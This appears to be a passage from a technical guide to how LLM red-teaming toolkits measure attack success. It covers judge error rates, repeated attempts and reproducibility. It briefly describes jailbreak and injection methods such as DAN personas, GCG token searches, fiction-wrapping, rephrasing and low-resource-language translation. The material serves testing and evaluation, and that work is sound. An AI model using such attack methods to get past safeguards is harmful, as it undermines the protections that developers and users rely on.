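A good test environment copies the live system's permissions exactly but replaces its customer data, passwords and outside connections with harmless substitutes. If the real assistant can read every customer's orders because someone set its permissions too broadly, a copy with correct permissions won't reveal the flaw. An agent test with crude mock tools can also go wrong in the same way as the simulated autonomous-attack test that Inspect Evals left out.

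## How often do the toolkits misjudge an answer?

In published checks of garak and PyRIT, judges have typically got 15% to 30% of answers wrong, and for a few kinds of attack they have got most answers wrong. Sending more prompts reduces sampling error but does not correct these mistakes, because a judge that misclassifies a certain kind of answer will do so at the same rate in a larger scan.

### The Fujitsu comparison of 2024

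In October 2024, Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research carried out the first check across several tools. They ran about 5,000 prompts from garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard against four models, then labelled 1,045 answers by hand to see how often each tool's judge was right.

The results are now out of date. The team used garak 0.9.0.14, Giskard 2.14.4 and PyRIT 0.2.2, a development version from almost two years before PyRIT 1.0. They gave no version number for CyberSecEval. The target models are just as old.

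To compare the tools, the researchers sorted about 35 kinds of attack into five categories. Gradient-based attacks use text that an optimisation program generated from a model's gradients. Context and continuation attacks are mostly meant to elicit bias, and code-generation attacks are meant to elicit malicious or insecure code. The first number in each cell below is the success rate according to the tool's own judge, and the number in brackets is the margin of error, both in percent.

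| Tool and category | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreak | 802 | 73 (17.2) | 39 (10.7) | 59 (16.3) | 55 (16.8) |
| garak, gradient-based | 41 | 48 (0.12) | 36 (0.1) | 51 (0.05) | 50 (0.2) |
| garak, context and continuation | 2,852 | 23 (26.4) | 21 (15.4) | 25 (13.2) | 11 (13.2) |
| garak, code generation | 252 | 74 (18.3) | 46 (16.6) | 82 (14.5) | 65 (15.2) |
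| PyRIT, jailbreak | 310 | 8 (0.01) | 7 (0.03) | 30 (15.8) | 9 (8.9) |
| PyRIT, multi-turn | 20 | 31 (0.1) | 9 (22.7) | 19 (0.2) | 45 (16.9) |
| Giskard, jailbreak | 90 | 57 (11.1) | 10 (12.6) | 18 (7.2) | 8 (3.1) |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 100 | 40 (9.1) | 20 (15.6) | 16 (0.2) | 26 (11.2) |
| CyberSecEval, code generation | 757 | 10 (19.3) | 14 (18.1) | 14 (19.0) | 20 (19.8) |
| CyberSecEval, jailbreak | 251 | 51 (13.3) | 45 (10.7) | 47 (12.1) | 49 (14.3) |

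Brokman and colleagues concluded that PyRIT's judges were the most reliable. Garak had the largest margin of error, 26%, which they say corresponds to a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks.

The labelled answers included only clear successes and clear failures. A judge is most likely to misjudge ambiguous answers, so the real error rates were probably higher.

### Margins too small to be real

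Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a formula for the margin of error, and the paper refers readers to a separate supplement for details of the method. In that category, 26% of garak's verdicts may have been wrong and the judge may have missed 37% of the successful attacks, but the paper does not confirm this. It also draws the margins as error bars around the success rates, which cannot be right in every case. For example, CyberSecEval's code tests flagged 10% of Command R's answers with a margin of 19.3, so the bar would extend below zero.

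Nine of the 40 margins are too small to be observed error rates. For example, PyRIT's multi-turn margin is 0.1% for Command R and 0.2% for Mistral Small, but on 20 prompts a single mistake is 5%. The researchers labelled 45 of these conversations. If they divided them evenly, each model had about 11, and one mistake would be 9% of its sample. A conventional margin of error, which measures sampling uncertainty, would also be larger than PyRIT's margins, at about 20 percentage points for a 31% success rate on 20 prompts.

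PyRIT's jailbreak margin of 0.01% for Command R would mean one mistake in 10,000 answers, but the team labelled only 120 answers to PyRIT's single-turn attacks, too few to measure a rate that low. All four of garak's gradient-based margins and one of Giskard's have the same problem.

Some of these numbers may be fractions that the authors printed as percentages, so that 0.1 means 10%. This is only a guess, but it would turn PyRIT's two tiny multi-turn margins into two and four mistakes in 20, which is at least possible. The ranking of the tools depends on how one treats the nine cells:

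| Tool | Average margin as printed | Without the nine tiny margins | With the nine read as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 8% | 16% | 12% |
| Giskard | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| garak | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| CyberSecEval | 16% | 16% | 16% |

PyRIT ranks first only if its tiny margins are correct. Without them, its average is the same as garak's and CyberSecEval's, so the study does not establish that PyRIT's judges were the most reliable. The case for Giskard's judges is stronger. The broader finding that every tool's judge made frequent mistakes holds either way, because the other 31 margins are all above 3% and most are above 10%.

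### How judges go wrong

Brokman and colleagues describe five mistakes in detail, and in four of them the judge missed a successful attack. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so when a target adopted a jailbreak persona and said it was willing to produce unethical content, the rule counted a refusal. Garak missed an attack because its detector looked for the persona's name followed by a colon, and the target wrote the name without one.

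Model-based judges made subtler mistakes. In one of PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the target's message contained two replies, a refusal followed by practical advice on hiding online activity. The judge's explanation mentioned the advice, but it classified the attack as failed on the grounds that any refusal meant failure.

The false alarm came from Giskard, which can use one language model to write requirements for the target and another to check whether the target's answers meet them. The target had properly refused to help with hacking, but the first model had invented a requirement that it offer users a way to report problems. The second model marked the refusal as a failure because it didn't offer one.

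In the remaining case, CyberSecEval passed an answer containing code meant to keep an attacker's servers hard to find. Its output included no reason for the verdict, so nobody could tell what had gone wrong. PyRIT and Giskard prompt the judge for an explanation, without which the misunderstanding about the two replies would have been much harder to diagnose.

A developer can fix the missing colon by changing one pattern. Rewording a model's instructions may correct one mistake and cause others, so the developer needs to retest the model on labelled answers after each change.

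Microsoft had similar problems with PyRIT. Song (2026), in *Scoring Scorers*, writes that its early model-based judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies or harmless answers that sounded dangerous, and missed harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording. The text being graded can also sway the model that grades it. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, found that isolating the text by presenting it as a tool's output did not reliably help.

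### What the errors do to a score

The effect on a success rate depends on the judge's *sensitivity*, which is another name for recall, and its *specificity*, the share of failed attacks that it correctly records as failures. The observed rate combines the successes it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

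true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge misses 37% of successful attacks, so its sensitivity is 0.63, and assume a specificity of 0.95. If it reports a 20% success rate, the true rate is:

(0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 26%

Out of 1,000 answers, about 259 are real successes, and the judge catches 163 of them. It also wrongly flags 37 of the 741 failures as successes, so it counts 200 successes in total.

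The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. If the specificity is actually 0.90, the same observed rate gives a corrected rate of 19% instead of 26%. Dividing by 0.58 also magnifies sampling error, so an uncertainty of 3 points in the observed rate becomes about 5 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also produce a negative number. For example, an observed rate of 3% with a specificity of 0.95 gives about −3%, which indicates that false alarms could account for every hit.

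For a target that resists most attacks, specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity. Repeated attempts make at least one false alarm more likely. If garak collects five answers to a prompt that never works, a judge with a specificity of 0.95 has a 23% chance of wrongly flagging at least one (1 − 0.95⁵), assuming its mistakes are independent. This would inflate garak's hit@5 far more than the plain success rate.

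The formula also assumes that the verdicts did not affect the attack, so it cannot repair a PyRIT multi-turn score.

### PyRIT's judges against human labels

To measure PyRIT's scorers, Microsoft had members of its red team and outside specialists write and grade several hundred prompts and answers, which took months. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives the results for ten configurations. The two judges below both use GPT-4o. The refusal-based judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, while the true/false judge decides directly whether the attack met its objective. Microsoft publishes their precision, recall and accuracy, and those figures fit a set of 395 answers, of which 191 were successes:

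| Judge | Successes caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-based | 183 of 191 | 58 of 204 | 96% | 72% | 83% |
| True/false | 134 of 191 | 17 of 204 | 70% | 92% | 81% |

The accuracy figures are almost the same, but the two judges would give very different reports on the same target. If their error rates stayed the same, they would report:

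| True success rate | Refusal-based judge | True/false judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 35% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% | 39% |

The refusal-based judge makes a well-defended model look weak because it counts an answer that changes the subject as a successful attack. The true/false judge overstates low attack success rates by less, but it understates high ones. Its errors cancel out only when the true success rate is about 22%.

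Microsoft still ranks the refusal-based judge higher because it ranks by F1, which is 0.85 for that judge and 0.78 for the true/false judge. PyRIT labels the configuration with the highest F1 so that users can select it. F1 doesn't count the failed attacks that a judge correctly identifies. This matters little in Microsoft's set, where nearly half the answers are successful attacks, but it can mislead a team whose target resists nine attacks out of ten. That team would get a more accurate success rate from the true/false judge.

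Another configuration had a precision of 98.9%, so only about 1% of the answers it flagged were false alarms. But it did not make the top five by F1, which implies that it missed about half of the successes or more. Two true/false judges with the same model and temperature (a setting that controls randomness) had recalls of 70% and 55%, presumably because their instructions differed.

The accuracy of PyRIT's graded scorers also varies by subject. On violence, GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for Azure's content filter. On software exploits, GPT-4o's average error was 0.34, more than one full step on a five-point scale, and its agreement with people was weak by Microsoft's standard. An error that large can easily push a score over a threshold. The result fits the red team's experience that models judge cybersecurity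 less reliably than hate speech.

According to Song, PyRIT's scanner now prints a scorer's accuracy figures beside the attack results if Microsoft has tested that exact configuration. Changing the scorer's model, temperature or instructions creates a new configuration, so the scanner has no published figures to show for a customised scorer. Users can measure its accuracy themselves by running it on Microsoft's labelled answers.

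### Garak's judges in 2026

The closest repeat of the 2024 comparison appears to be *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a Fujitsu study from March 2026. It covers only garak, at version 0.13.2, so it doesn't show how the current judges in PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard compare with garak's. The researchers collected about 23,000 answers from Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini. They judged the same answers twice, first with garak's default detectors, most of which are rule-based, and then with the language model Grok 4.1.

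The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To estimate which was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge the answers in the 22 categories independently. Averaged over the categories, the default detectors matched this reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%. Some of the categories show how uneven the results were:

| Garak test | Default judge matched the reference | Grok 4.1 matched the reference |
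|---|---|---|
| False claims ("misleading") | 2% | 94% |
| Malware requests | 21% | 95% |
| Repeated words ("divergence") | 37% | 100% |
| DAN jailbreaks | 66% | 92% |
| Encoded text | 72% | 74% |
| Direct prompt injection | 80% | 91% |
| TAP | 82% | 75% |
| Replay of books and news | 88% | 79% |
| Invented packages | 90% | 96% |
| Impossible flights and similar ("snowball") | 99% | 99% |

The 2% accuracy on false claims is strange, because reversing every verdict would make the judge 98% accurate. The detector and the reference may have used opposite definitions of success, or someone may have reversed the scores. Leaving this category out raises the default judges' average from 72% to 76%.

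The same test casts doubt on the 37% error rate from 2024, which came from garak's context and continuation category. Brokman and colleagues list only a test called "continuation" in that category, but the 90 answers they labelled for it came from the misleading test and one other. In 2026, garak's default judge and Grok disagreed on 97% of answers from the misleading test and only 1.3% of those from the continuation test. If the detectors had similar strengths in 2024, the sample greatly overstated the category's error rate.

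The newer study also has a weakness, because its reference is another language model, GPT-5.2. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against 200 human labels and found 93% agreement, but the first author did all the labelling. GPT-5.2 wrongly marked ten attacks as successful and missed four that were, so it leaned towards flagging answers.

More seriously, GPT-5.2 received only the goal of the test, the prompt and the answer. It had no list of real software packages, whereas garak's detector checks names against one. When GPT-5.2 and Grok agree that a package is invented, it may be a real one that neither model recognised. The same problem can arise with replayed text if the judges can't identify the missing name. The comparison is therefore more convincing for jailbreaks and malware requests, where the answer itself usually shows whether the attack worked.

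The study also treats disagreement as uncertainty in the success rate, of up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This can overstate the uncertainty, because false alarms and misses offset each other. If a judge makes ten of each in 100 answers, it is wrong 20% of the time, but the measured success rate is still correct.

A team can benefit from replacing only some of the detectors. In the study, using Grok for all 22 categories added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the detectors where the switch would help most raised agreement to 88.6% for $1.66. Grok did worse than the default detectors in four categories, including TAP. A majority vote of three models did slightly worse than Grok alone.

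In 2024, Brokman and colleagues proposed that a scanner should qualify to test a risk only if its judge reaches a minimum accuracy. With a minimum of 80%, garak would have qualified in ten of the 22 categories using its default judges.

### The same models with different instructions

When a language model replaces a rule as the judge, someone still has to define success. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave the same three models (GPT-5.2, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) two sets of instructions and compared their majority verdicts with human labels on 1,100 answers. Across three collections of answers, the judges averaged 71% accuracy with the first set, taken from an existing benchmark, and 90% with the second.

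The first set led the judges to confuse discussing a harmful topic with helping someone do harm. They caught 91% of the harmful answers, but a third of the answers they flagged were harmless. Under the second set, the judges checked whether the answer gave real help. They caught fewer of the harmful answers, 86%, but only 9% of the answers they flagged were harmless. An answer that explains why lock picking works but gives no usable method might be flagged under the first set but not the second.

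The gain was 33 points on the smallest collection of answers and 4 on another. The researchers appear to have changed the instructions after the first version failed on these same collections, so the gain could be smaller on new answers.

Readers therefore can't interpret a score if they know only that a model judged the answers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found that developers had still not agreed on a standard way to judge answers. Judges trained specially for the task often agreed poorly with human judgments or had faulty code, and studies that used general models were hard to compare because they gave those models different instructions. Its companion package, JudgeZoo, collects 13 earlier judges and warns users when their settings differ from the originals.

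### Checking the judge by hand

Garak's maintainers grade a detector as "excellent" if its F1 is above 0.8. PyRIT's refusal-based judge would get that grade, even though it would report a 35% attack success rate when the true rate is 10%. According to garak's documentation, F1 may not mean much for detectors that look for a fixed marker, because a low score can come from missing successes that the detector was never designed to find.

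If garak lacks a detector's error rates, its confidence interval does not account for the detector's mistakes, so even a narrow interval can miss the true rate. In the earlier example, 500 independent answers with an observed rate of 20% would give an interval of about 16% to 24%, which excludes the true rate of 26%. Comparing the target with garak's reference models does not measure the detector's errors either.

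Garak's *analyze* describes a script that prints ten positive and ten negative examples from failing probes, which a team can use to check its own results. These examples are enough to expose a badly wrong judge, such as one that counts the word "unethical" as a refusal, but not to show that a judge is good. Even if ten flagged answers are all real failures, up to 26% of all flagged answers could still be false alarms, at 95% confidence.

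The reviewer also has to read answers that the judge passed, because any missed attacks are among them. This takes much more reading if successes are rare. Suppose a judge passes 950 of 1,000 answers, and 19 of those 950 were successful attacks. A random sample of 50 passed answers would contain one missed attack on average, and about a third of samples that size would contain none.

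## Can scores be compared across toolkits, models and versions?

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues tested GPT-4o for jailbreaks with four tools. The attack success rate was 55% with garak, 48.6% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 7.8% with Giskard. The model was the same each time, so the sevenfold gap between the highest and lowest rates comes from how the tools attack it and judge its responses.

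The tools sent different sets of prompts, ranging in size from 90 for Giskard to 802 for garak, and the prompts had different goals. Some of garak's urged the model to adopt the DAN persona, while CyberSecEval's were designed to extract secrets. The researchers put both under "jailbreak" because finer categories would have left little to compare. Garak also collected ten outputs per prompt by default at the time, whereas a single-turn PyRIT attack scores one reply. The extra outputs give a prompt more chances to succeed if a tester counts it as successful when any of its outputs is.

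The judges' mistakes explain only part of the gap. If 16.8% of garak's verdicts on GPT-4o were wrong, as the study's margin of error suggests, the true rate on garak's prompts would still be at least 38%. With PyRIT's margin of 8.9%, the true rate on its prompts would be at most 18%.

The tools also rank the four models in the study differently:

| Tool | Highest success rate | Second | Third | Lowest |
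|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Command R | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
| CyberSecEval | Command R | GPT-4o | Mistral Small | Llama 3 8B |
| PyRIT | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Command R | Llama 3 8B |
| Giskard | Command R | Mistral Small | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |

Command R looks most vulnerable in three of the tools' results, but in PyRIT's it is only one point above the lowest score. CyberSecEval's four rates are within six points of one another, about the sampling error for 251 prompts, so their order may be due to chance.

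### When two rates measure the same thing

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. It sets two conditions for comparing two rates. The probabilities must be worth comparing, and each rate must measure its own probability accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it had.

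Published jailbreak research contains a similar mistake. One paper reported that its method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG, an established attack. For each request, Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and picked the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

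When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that experiment, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most sampling settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

They also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

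The requests can break the second condition. The requests that earlier study counted as harmful included questions such as how subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. Answering the harmless requests raises a model's attack success rate, even though the model has done nothing wrong.

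### How attempts change the result

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 20% | 67.2% | 89.3% | Over 99.9% |

NVIDIA cut garak's default from ten outputs per prompt to five. For a prompt that works 5% of the time, this lowered the chance of getting at least one hit from 40.1% to 22.6%, with no change in the model. The average share of outputs that are hits did not change.

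Garak's PASS and FAIL verdicts also depend on the number of outputs per prompt, because a single hit fails a probe. If one output in 1,000 is a hit, a probe with 100 prompts has a 63% chance of a FAIL with ten outputs per prompt and a 39% chance with five.

A team that kept its old outputs can correct for this without rerunning anything. Garak's hit@k formula uses ten stored outputs to calculate the chance of at least one hit in five tries. For a prompt with one hit in ten, that chance is 1 − 126 ÷ 252, or 50%. Calculating the chance for ten tries from five stored outputs is harder, because the next five outputs are unknown.

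The simple formula also fails for adaptive attacks, where each try depends on the last. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open model. One wraps the request in layers of fiction and the other keeps rephrasing it:

| Attack | Original settings | Success rate | Revised settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
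| Fiction (DeepInception) | 1 answer | 32% | 5 answers | 66% |
| Rephrasing | Up to 25 answers in 5 searches | 64% | Up to 5 answers in 1 search | 16% |

Rephrasing led by 32 points under the original settings and trailed by 50 under the revised ones. The revised settings gave it fewer starting points and fewer answers, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The researchers also did not repeat the full runs to see how much the rates vary by chance. Still, the reversal shows that a ranking means little without knowing how many starting points and answers each method was given.

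In another test, they sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times. With one answer per request, it had complied with none of them. With 100 answers, a model-based judge found at least one success for half the requests, while one of the researchers, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, a rate of only 0.7% per answer would produce the 50% figure.

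### The settings behind a single number

An attack with adjustable settings has many success rates. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two attacks under every combination of a few settings and propose reporting three figures besides the best rate: the mean, the share of requests on which at least one combination worked (union coverage), and a *variant sensitivity measure*:

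variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

A value near 0 means that the best result is typical, and a value near 1 means that it is exceptional.

| Attack and target | Combinations | Best | Mean | Union coverage | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% | 0.43 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% | 0.80 |
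| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% | 0.84 |

The mean depends on which settings the tester includes. In the third row, 15 of the 36 combinations never worked. Testing only the six combinations with the most effective encoding would have lowered the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.19. With union coverage, the attacker gets 36 tries, so part of its lead over the best single combination may be another effect of repetition. Running the best combination 36 times would show how much of the lead comes from repetition.

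PyRIT users choose an attacker model, and that choice is also a setting. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested an attack that uses a helper model to write its prompts. Its success rate against the same target ranged from 27% to 61% depending on the helper. They consider two results comparable only if the target, attack, defence, requests and judge all match, along with their settings.

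Under this rule, almost no scores from the four toolkits can be compared directly. A looser standard is often enough in practice because some settings barely affect the result, but someone has to test which ones.

An attack's score can depend heavily on how success is judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translated the answers back. When success meant that the answer contained no stock refusal phrase, the attack worked in 96.0% of cases, the highest rate of the eight attacks. When a model judged whether the answer gave specific, convincing help, the success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. In 31 of the 50 selected answers from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request.

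Scores can depend as much on what the judge is shown as on which judge is used. Hong and colleagues scored the same saved answers twice with a HarmBench classifier. When the classifier was given the original harmful request with each answer, it marked 3% to 18% of the answers as harmful, depending on the helper model. When it was given the disguised version that the target had received, it marked 83% to 94%.

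Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both:

| Per 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| False alarms | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

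System B looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. This happens with real models. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their judges often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models. A team that compares two models therefore has to check the judge on answers from both.

### Should anyone treat the results as a benchmark?

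In the *garak* paper, Derczynski and colleagues say it is pointless to treat the tool's results as a benchmark, partly because users choose what to run each time. They also argue that reducing security to success rates defeats the purpose of red teaming, which is to help people make better decisions and build a more robust product.

They also object that public prompts become less useful over time. Developers fix the weaknesses that a known set exposes, and the prompts may enter training data through the web. Scores then improve while less and less of the set resembles current attacks. Suppose a model resists 60 well-known prompts out of 100 because its developer trained against them, and fails on 20 of the other 40. The overall attack success rate is 20%, but the rate on the 40 prompts that are still informative is 50%.

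CyberSecEval uses a fixed test because it serves a different need. A company choosing between two coding assistants can find out which one makes more known mistakes only if both answer the same questions. A fixed test also makes it easy for others to check a failed result.

CyberSecEval's questions also lose value as tests because they have been public for years, but some are affected more than others. Models did about as badly on the insecure-code test in 2026 as in 2024, so there is no sign that developers had trained them to pass it. The exploitation tests use randomly generated programs, which protects them, but the false-refusal and attack-compliance requests have no such protection.

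In practice, the distinction between scanners and benchmarks has blurred. Brokman and colleagues report that by late 2024 OWASP, the security organisation, had listed scanners such as garak under "LLM Automated Benchmarking". They also propose a public platform for benchmarking the scanners themselves.

Derczynski and colleagues are right about league tables of vendors, but their argument is too sweeping for a team that scans one product before and after a change. If the garak version, settings and judge stay the same, a large fall in hits is useful evidence that the change helped against those prompts. The team should also keep some prompts private, since a fix can target the public ones. For some findings, the hit rate doesn't matter. If an assistant reveals a real password, the team has to fix the leak, whether it took one try or 500.

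### Faulty code and runs that do not repeat

Two teams can also get different rates from the same attack because one team's code has a bug. In November 2025, *AdversariaLLM* reported several bugs in existing research code and offered corrected versions of 12 attacks.

One bug affects attacks such as GCG, which search for an effective string of tokens. The search can return a sequence that an attacker could never produce by typing, because the software that splits text into tokens would merge some neighbouring pieces.

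Earlier code checked only the attack string and missed merges where the string meets the request or the markers around a user's message. The corrected code checks the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs, it rejected 2% more sequences than existing filters, and the extra rejections affected 94% of the runs.

Fixing the search bug and other errors in token handling raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same model weights, requests and attack method. A researcher who reports that a new attack beats GCG by 20% may only have beaten a faulty implementation of it. Handwritten prompts like garak's DAN collection avoid the search bug, but errors in the markers around a message can affect any test of a locally run model.

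Processing several prompts together saves time but can change the answers. With the standard code and settings that should have removed all randomness, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same 256-token answer in a group as it did alone only 19% of the time. The corrected code raised this to 71%. Some models' message formats insert the current date, so a rerun a week later sends a slightly different input. AdversariaLLM saves the exact tokens sent at every step, so users can see such differences.

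It records the number of queries, the time and the computation used for each attack, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of collecting answers. Its developers say that, of these measures, garak records only the time for a whole run. Their methods mostly suit models with public weights. With a hosted model, the tester can't see how the provider groups requests or what it adds to them.

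*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) addresses faulty copies in another way. It turns attacks from published papers into running code and checks each copy by trying to reproduce the paper's own result, using the same target, settings and judge where possible. It then runs the attacks on a common set of requests with a fixed GPT-4o judge to make them easier to compare.

### The toolkits as infrastructure

The four toolkits differ in how easily a team can repeat a run and use the results elsewhere. In the CyberSecEval column, any details about running, data or cost refer to the Inspect Evals port.

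| | garak 0.18.0 | PyRIT 1.2.1 | ART 1.20.1 | CyberSecEval 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Command line | Command line, browser interface, Python | Python library | Command line, Python |
| Targets | Local and hosted models, web endpoints, Python functions | Local and hosted models, web endpoints, applications in a browser | Classifiers, object detectors, speech recognisers | Language models |
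| Repeatability | Static prompts repeat; answers and adaptive probes vary | Scenarios repeat; answers and adaptive attacks vary | Good if the user fixes random starting points | Fixed data and order; answers and model-based judges vary |
| Logs | Prompts, answers and verdicts in a JSONL file | Database of prompts, answers and scores | Left to the user's script | One Inspect log per task and model |
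| Report | Web page and hit log | Scanner output, browser view, exported conversations | Numbers returned to the script | Scores for each task |
| Automated build checks | Runs unattended, but one hit fails a probe | Scanner runs unattended; RAMPART adds pass thresholds | Can run inside a test script | Small samples are practical |
| Running cost | About $15 for a scan in the Fujitsu study of March 2026 | Extra calls to attacker and scorer models | Mainly computing time | About $29 to $213 per model for eight tasks |
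| Licence | Apache 2.0 | MIT | MIT | MIT for the benchmark code |
| Release pace | Versions 0.14 to 0.18 during 2026 | Versions 1.0 to 1.2.1 between July and December 2026 | No release from July 2025 to June 2026 | Four versions from 2023 to 2025 |

Frequent releases bring newer attacks, but they make scores harder to compare over time. When a team updates its toolkit and changes its model together, it can separate the two effects by running the new toolkit version on the old model. Suppose the old model scored 12% with the old version, and with the new version the old model scores 20% and the new model 18%. The toolkit update raised the score by 8 points, and the new model is slightly safer because it scores 2 points lower than the old one on the same version. The team has to run this comparison while the old model is still available, which for a hosted model may not be long.

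Chance also affects the results of automated build checks, which test each new version of a product before release. Suppose attacks on a product succeed 5% of the time, and a check makes 100 independent attempts. If the check blocks any build with more than five successful attacks, it will block 38% of builds that are no worse than before. Blocking only builds with ten or more cuts this to 3%, but the check then misses a doubling of the success rate to 10% almost half the time. A small check can catch a large drop in safety, but a larger scheduled scan is better for measuring gradual change.

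### What a shared harness can fix

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, is a *shared harness*, meaning common software that sends test questions to models and records the results. The Inspect Evals port of CyberSecEval uses a fixed version of the dataset, keeps the questions in the same order by default, and has numbered task versions with a public changelog. The commands used to produce its results are also published, so another team can see what was run, which is impossible for many published success rates.

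Running different tests in the same harness does not make them equivalent. If someone moved garak's and PyRIT's jailbreak tests into Inspect and scored both with one judge, the 55% and 9% scores would no longer reflect different judges, but they would still come from different prompts with different goals.

Users can also change a harness's settings. In the April 2026 run, the maintainers ran each injection question once instead of the default four times. Their commands set the temperature to 1.0 for the GPT models but did not set it for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so readers have to look up which value applied. The published results come from version 1-A of the tasks, which had reached version 3-B by 21 April.

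Models can get the same score in different ways, so a score should be reported with its components. In the attack-compliance results, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0.652 (15 of 23). GPT-5.4 refused nothing and gave 15 harmless answers, while Claude refused ten requests and gave five harmless answers. A company that wants an assistant for its security staff might find GPT-5.4 far more useful.

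The published counts for GPT-5.1 are five malicious answers, five refusals and 12 harmless answers, which total 22 instead of 23. Its score of 0.739 is the 17 refusals and harmless answers divided by 23, so the unclassified answer lowered the score as much as a malicious one would. The maintainers later changed the scoring of other tasks to log a warning when the code cannot read a verdict.

Scores from hosted models also may not be comparable over time, because a provider can change the model, a filter or the surrounding software without changing the name customers use. Hong and colleagues therefore treat these scores as measurements at a particular time, not as lasting properties of the model.

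### What a report has to state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a list of details to publish with a success rate, and Hong and colleagues save a similar record with every result. Adapted to the four toolkits, a reusable score needs:

- **The target:** the exact model identifier, the date, the system prompt, the temperature, and any filters or tools.
- **The toolkit:** its version, the probes or scenarios, and every setting that differs from the default.
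- **The prompts:** their source, their number and how the tester selected them.
- **The attempts:** tries per prompt, turn limits, stopping rules, and the attacker model if there is one.
- **The unit:** whether the rate counts outputs, prompts or goals.
- **The judge:** its version, instructions, inputs and threshold, with its error rates on answers from this target.
- **A baseline:** the result of sending the plain request the same number of times.
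- **The counts:** successes, attempts and answers without a verdict, along with the uncertainty.

For example, a team might report that on 3 December 2026 it used garak 0.18.0 to send its recipe assistant 100 prompts from one named probe, five times each, and that the default detector flagged 25 of the 500 outputs. The team might add that, in a set of 100 hand-labelled answers from the assistant, the detector flagged 18 of the 20 successful attacks and 3 of the 80 failed ones.

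Another team could then apply the usual correction for judge errors and find that the true success rate is probably nearer 1.4% than the reported 5%. It could also see that this estimate is uncertain, because with only 80 labelled failures, the detector's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. The true success rate could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to almost 5%. If the first team also kept the 500 answers, anyone with access to them could rescore them later with a better judge.

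## What do MITRE ATLAS and standalone tools cover that the four miss?

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, from finding out which model a company uses to stealing its data. Garak, PyRIT, ART and CyberSecEval can test only part of it, because they mostly send inputs to a model and score the outputs. Several standalone tools are better suited to testing finished applications or agents, or to running controlled experiments, but they also omit most of what an intruder does before reaching the model and after leaving it.

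### What ATLAS contains

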